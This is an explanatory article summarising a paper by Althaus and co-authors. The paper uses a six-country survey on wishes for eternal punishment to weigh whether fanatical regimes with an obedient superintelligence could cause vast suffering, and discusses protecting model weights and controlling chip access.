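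Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults online in six countries to see whether anyone would want this, and kept the responses of the 1,084 who passed their checks. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 percent wanted someone to create a hell for evil people, chose "forever" as the length of punishment and thought at least 1 percent of humanity deserved unbearable pain. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, the share was 19 to 25 percent.

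According to the paper, answers to such abstract questions are notoriously unreliable, and many people contradicted themselves. The survey did not cover Iran or North Korea, and it asked ordinary people rather than rulers. If the answers are informative at all, they also suggest that the wish for endless punishment is not confined to isolated states.

For North Korea or Iran to cause suffering on this scale, its regime would have to survive into an age of superintelligence, get a system that obeyed it, and gain a lasting share of the resources in space. It would also have to want extreme suffering for its own sake, beyond the suffering it inflicts to stay in power, and stronger states would have to be unable or unwilling to stop it.

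The paper gives reasons to think that each step is possible. AI could help a regime crush dissent permanently, and nuclear weapons already discourage outsiders from intervening in North Korea. These reasons don't show that all the steps are likely to happen, and the weapons record bears only on the first few. It shows that such regimes can last for decades and obtain a few very dangerous technologies, but it provides almost no evidence about what they would do with a share of the universe.

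The argument therefore depends on how much a small chance of enormous harm should matter. If it should matter a lot, there is reason to protect model weights and control access to chips even if these regimes will probably never get superintelligence. Althaus and his co-authors favour both measures, but they do not think fanatics must be removed from power whatever the consequences, because trying to remove them could start a war.
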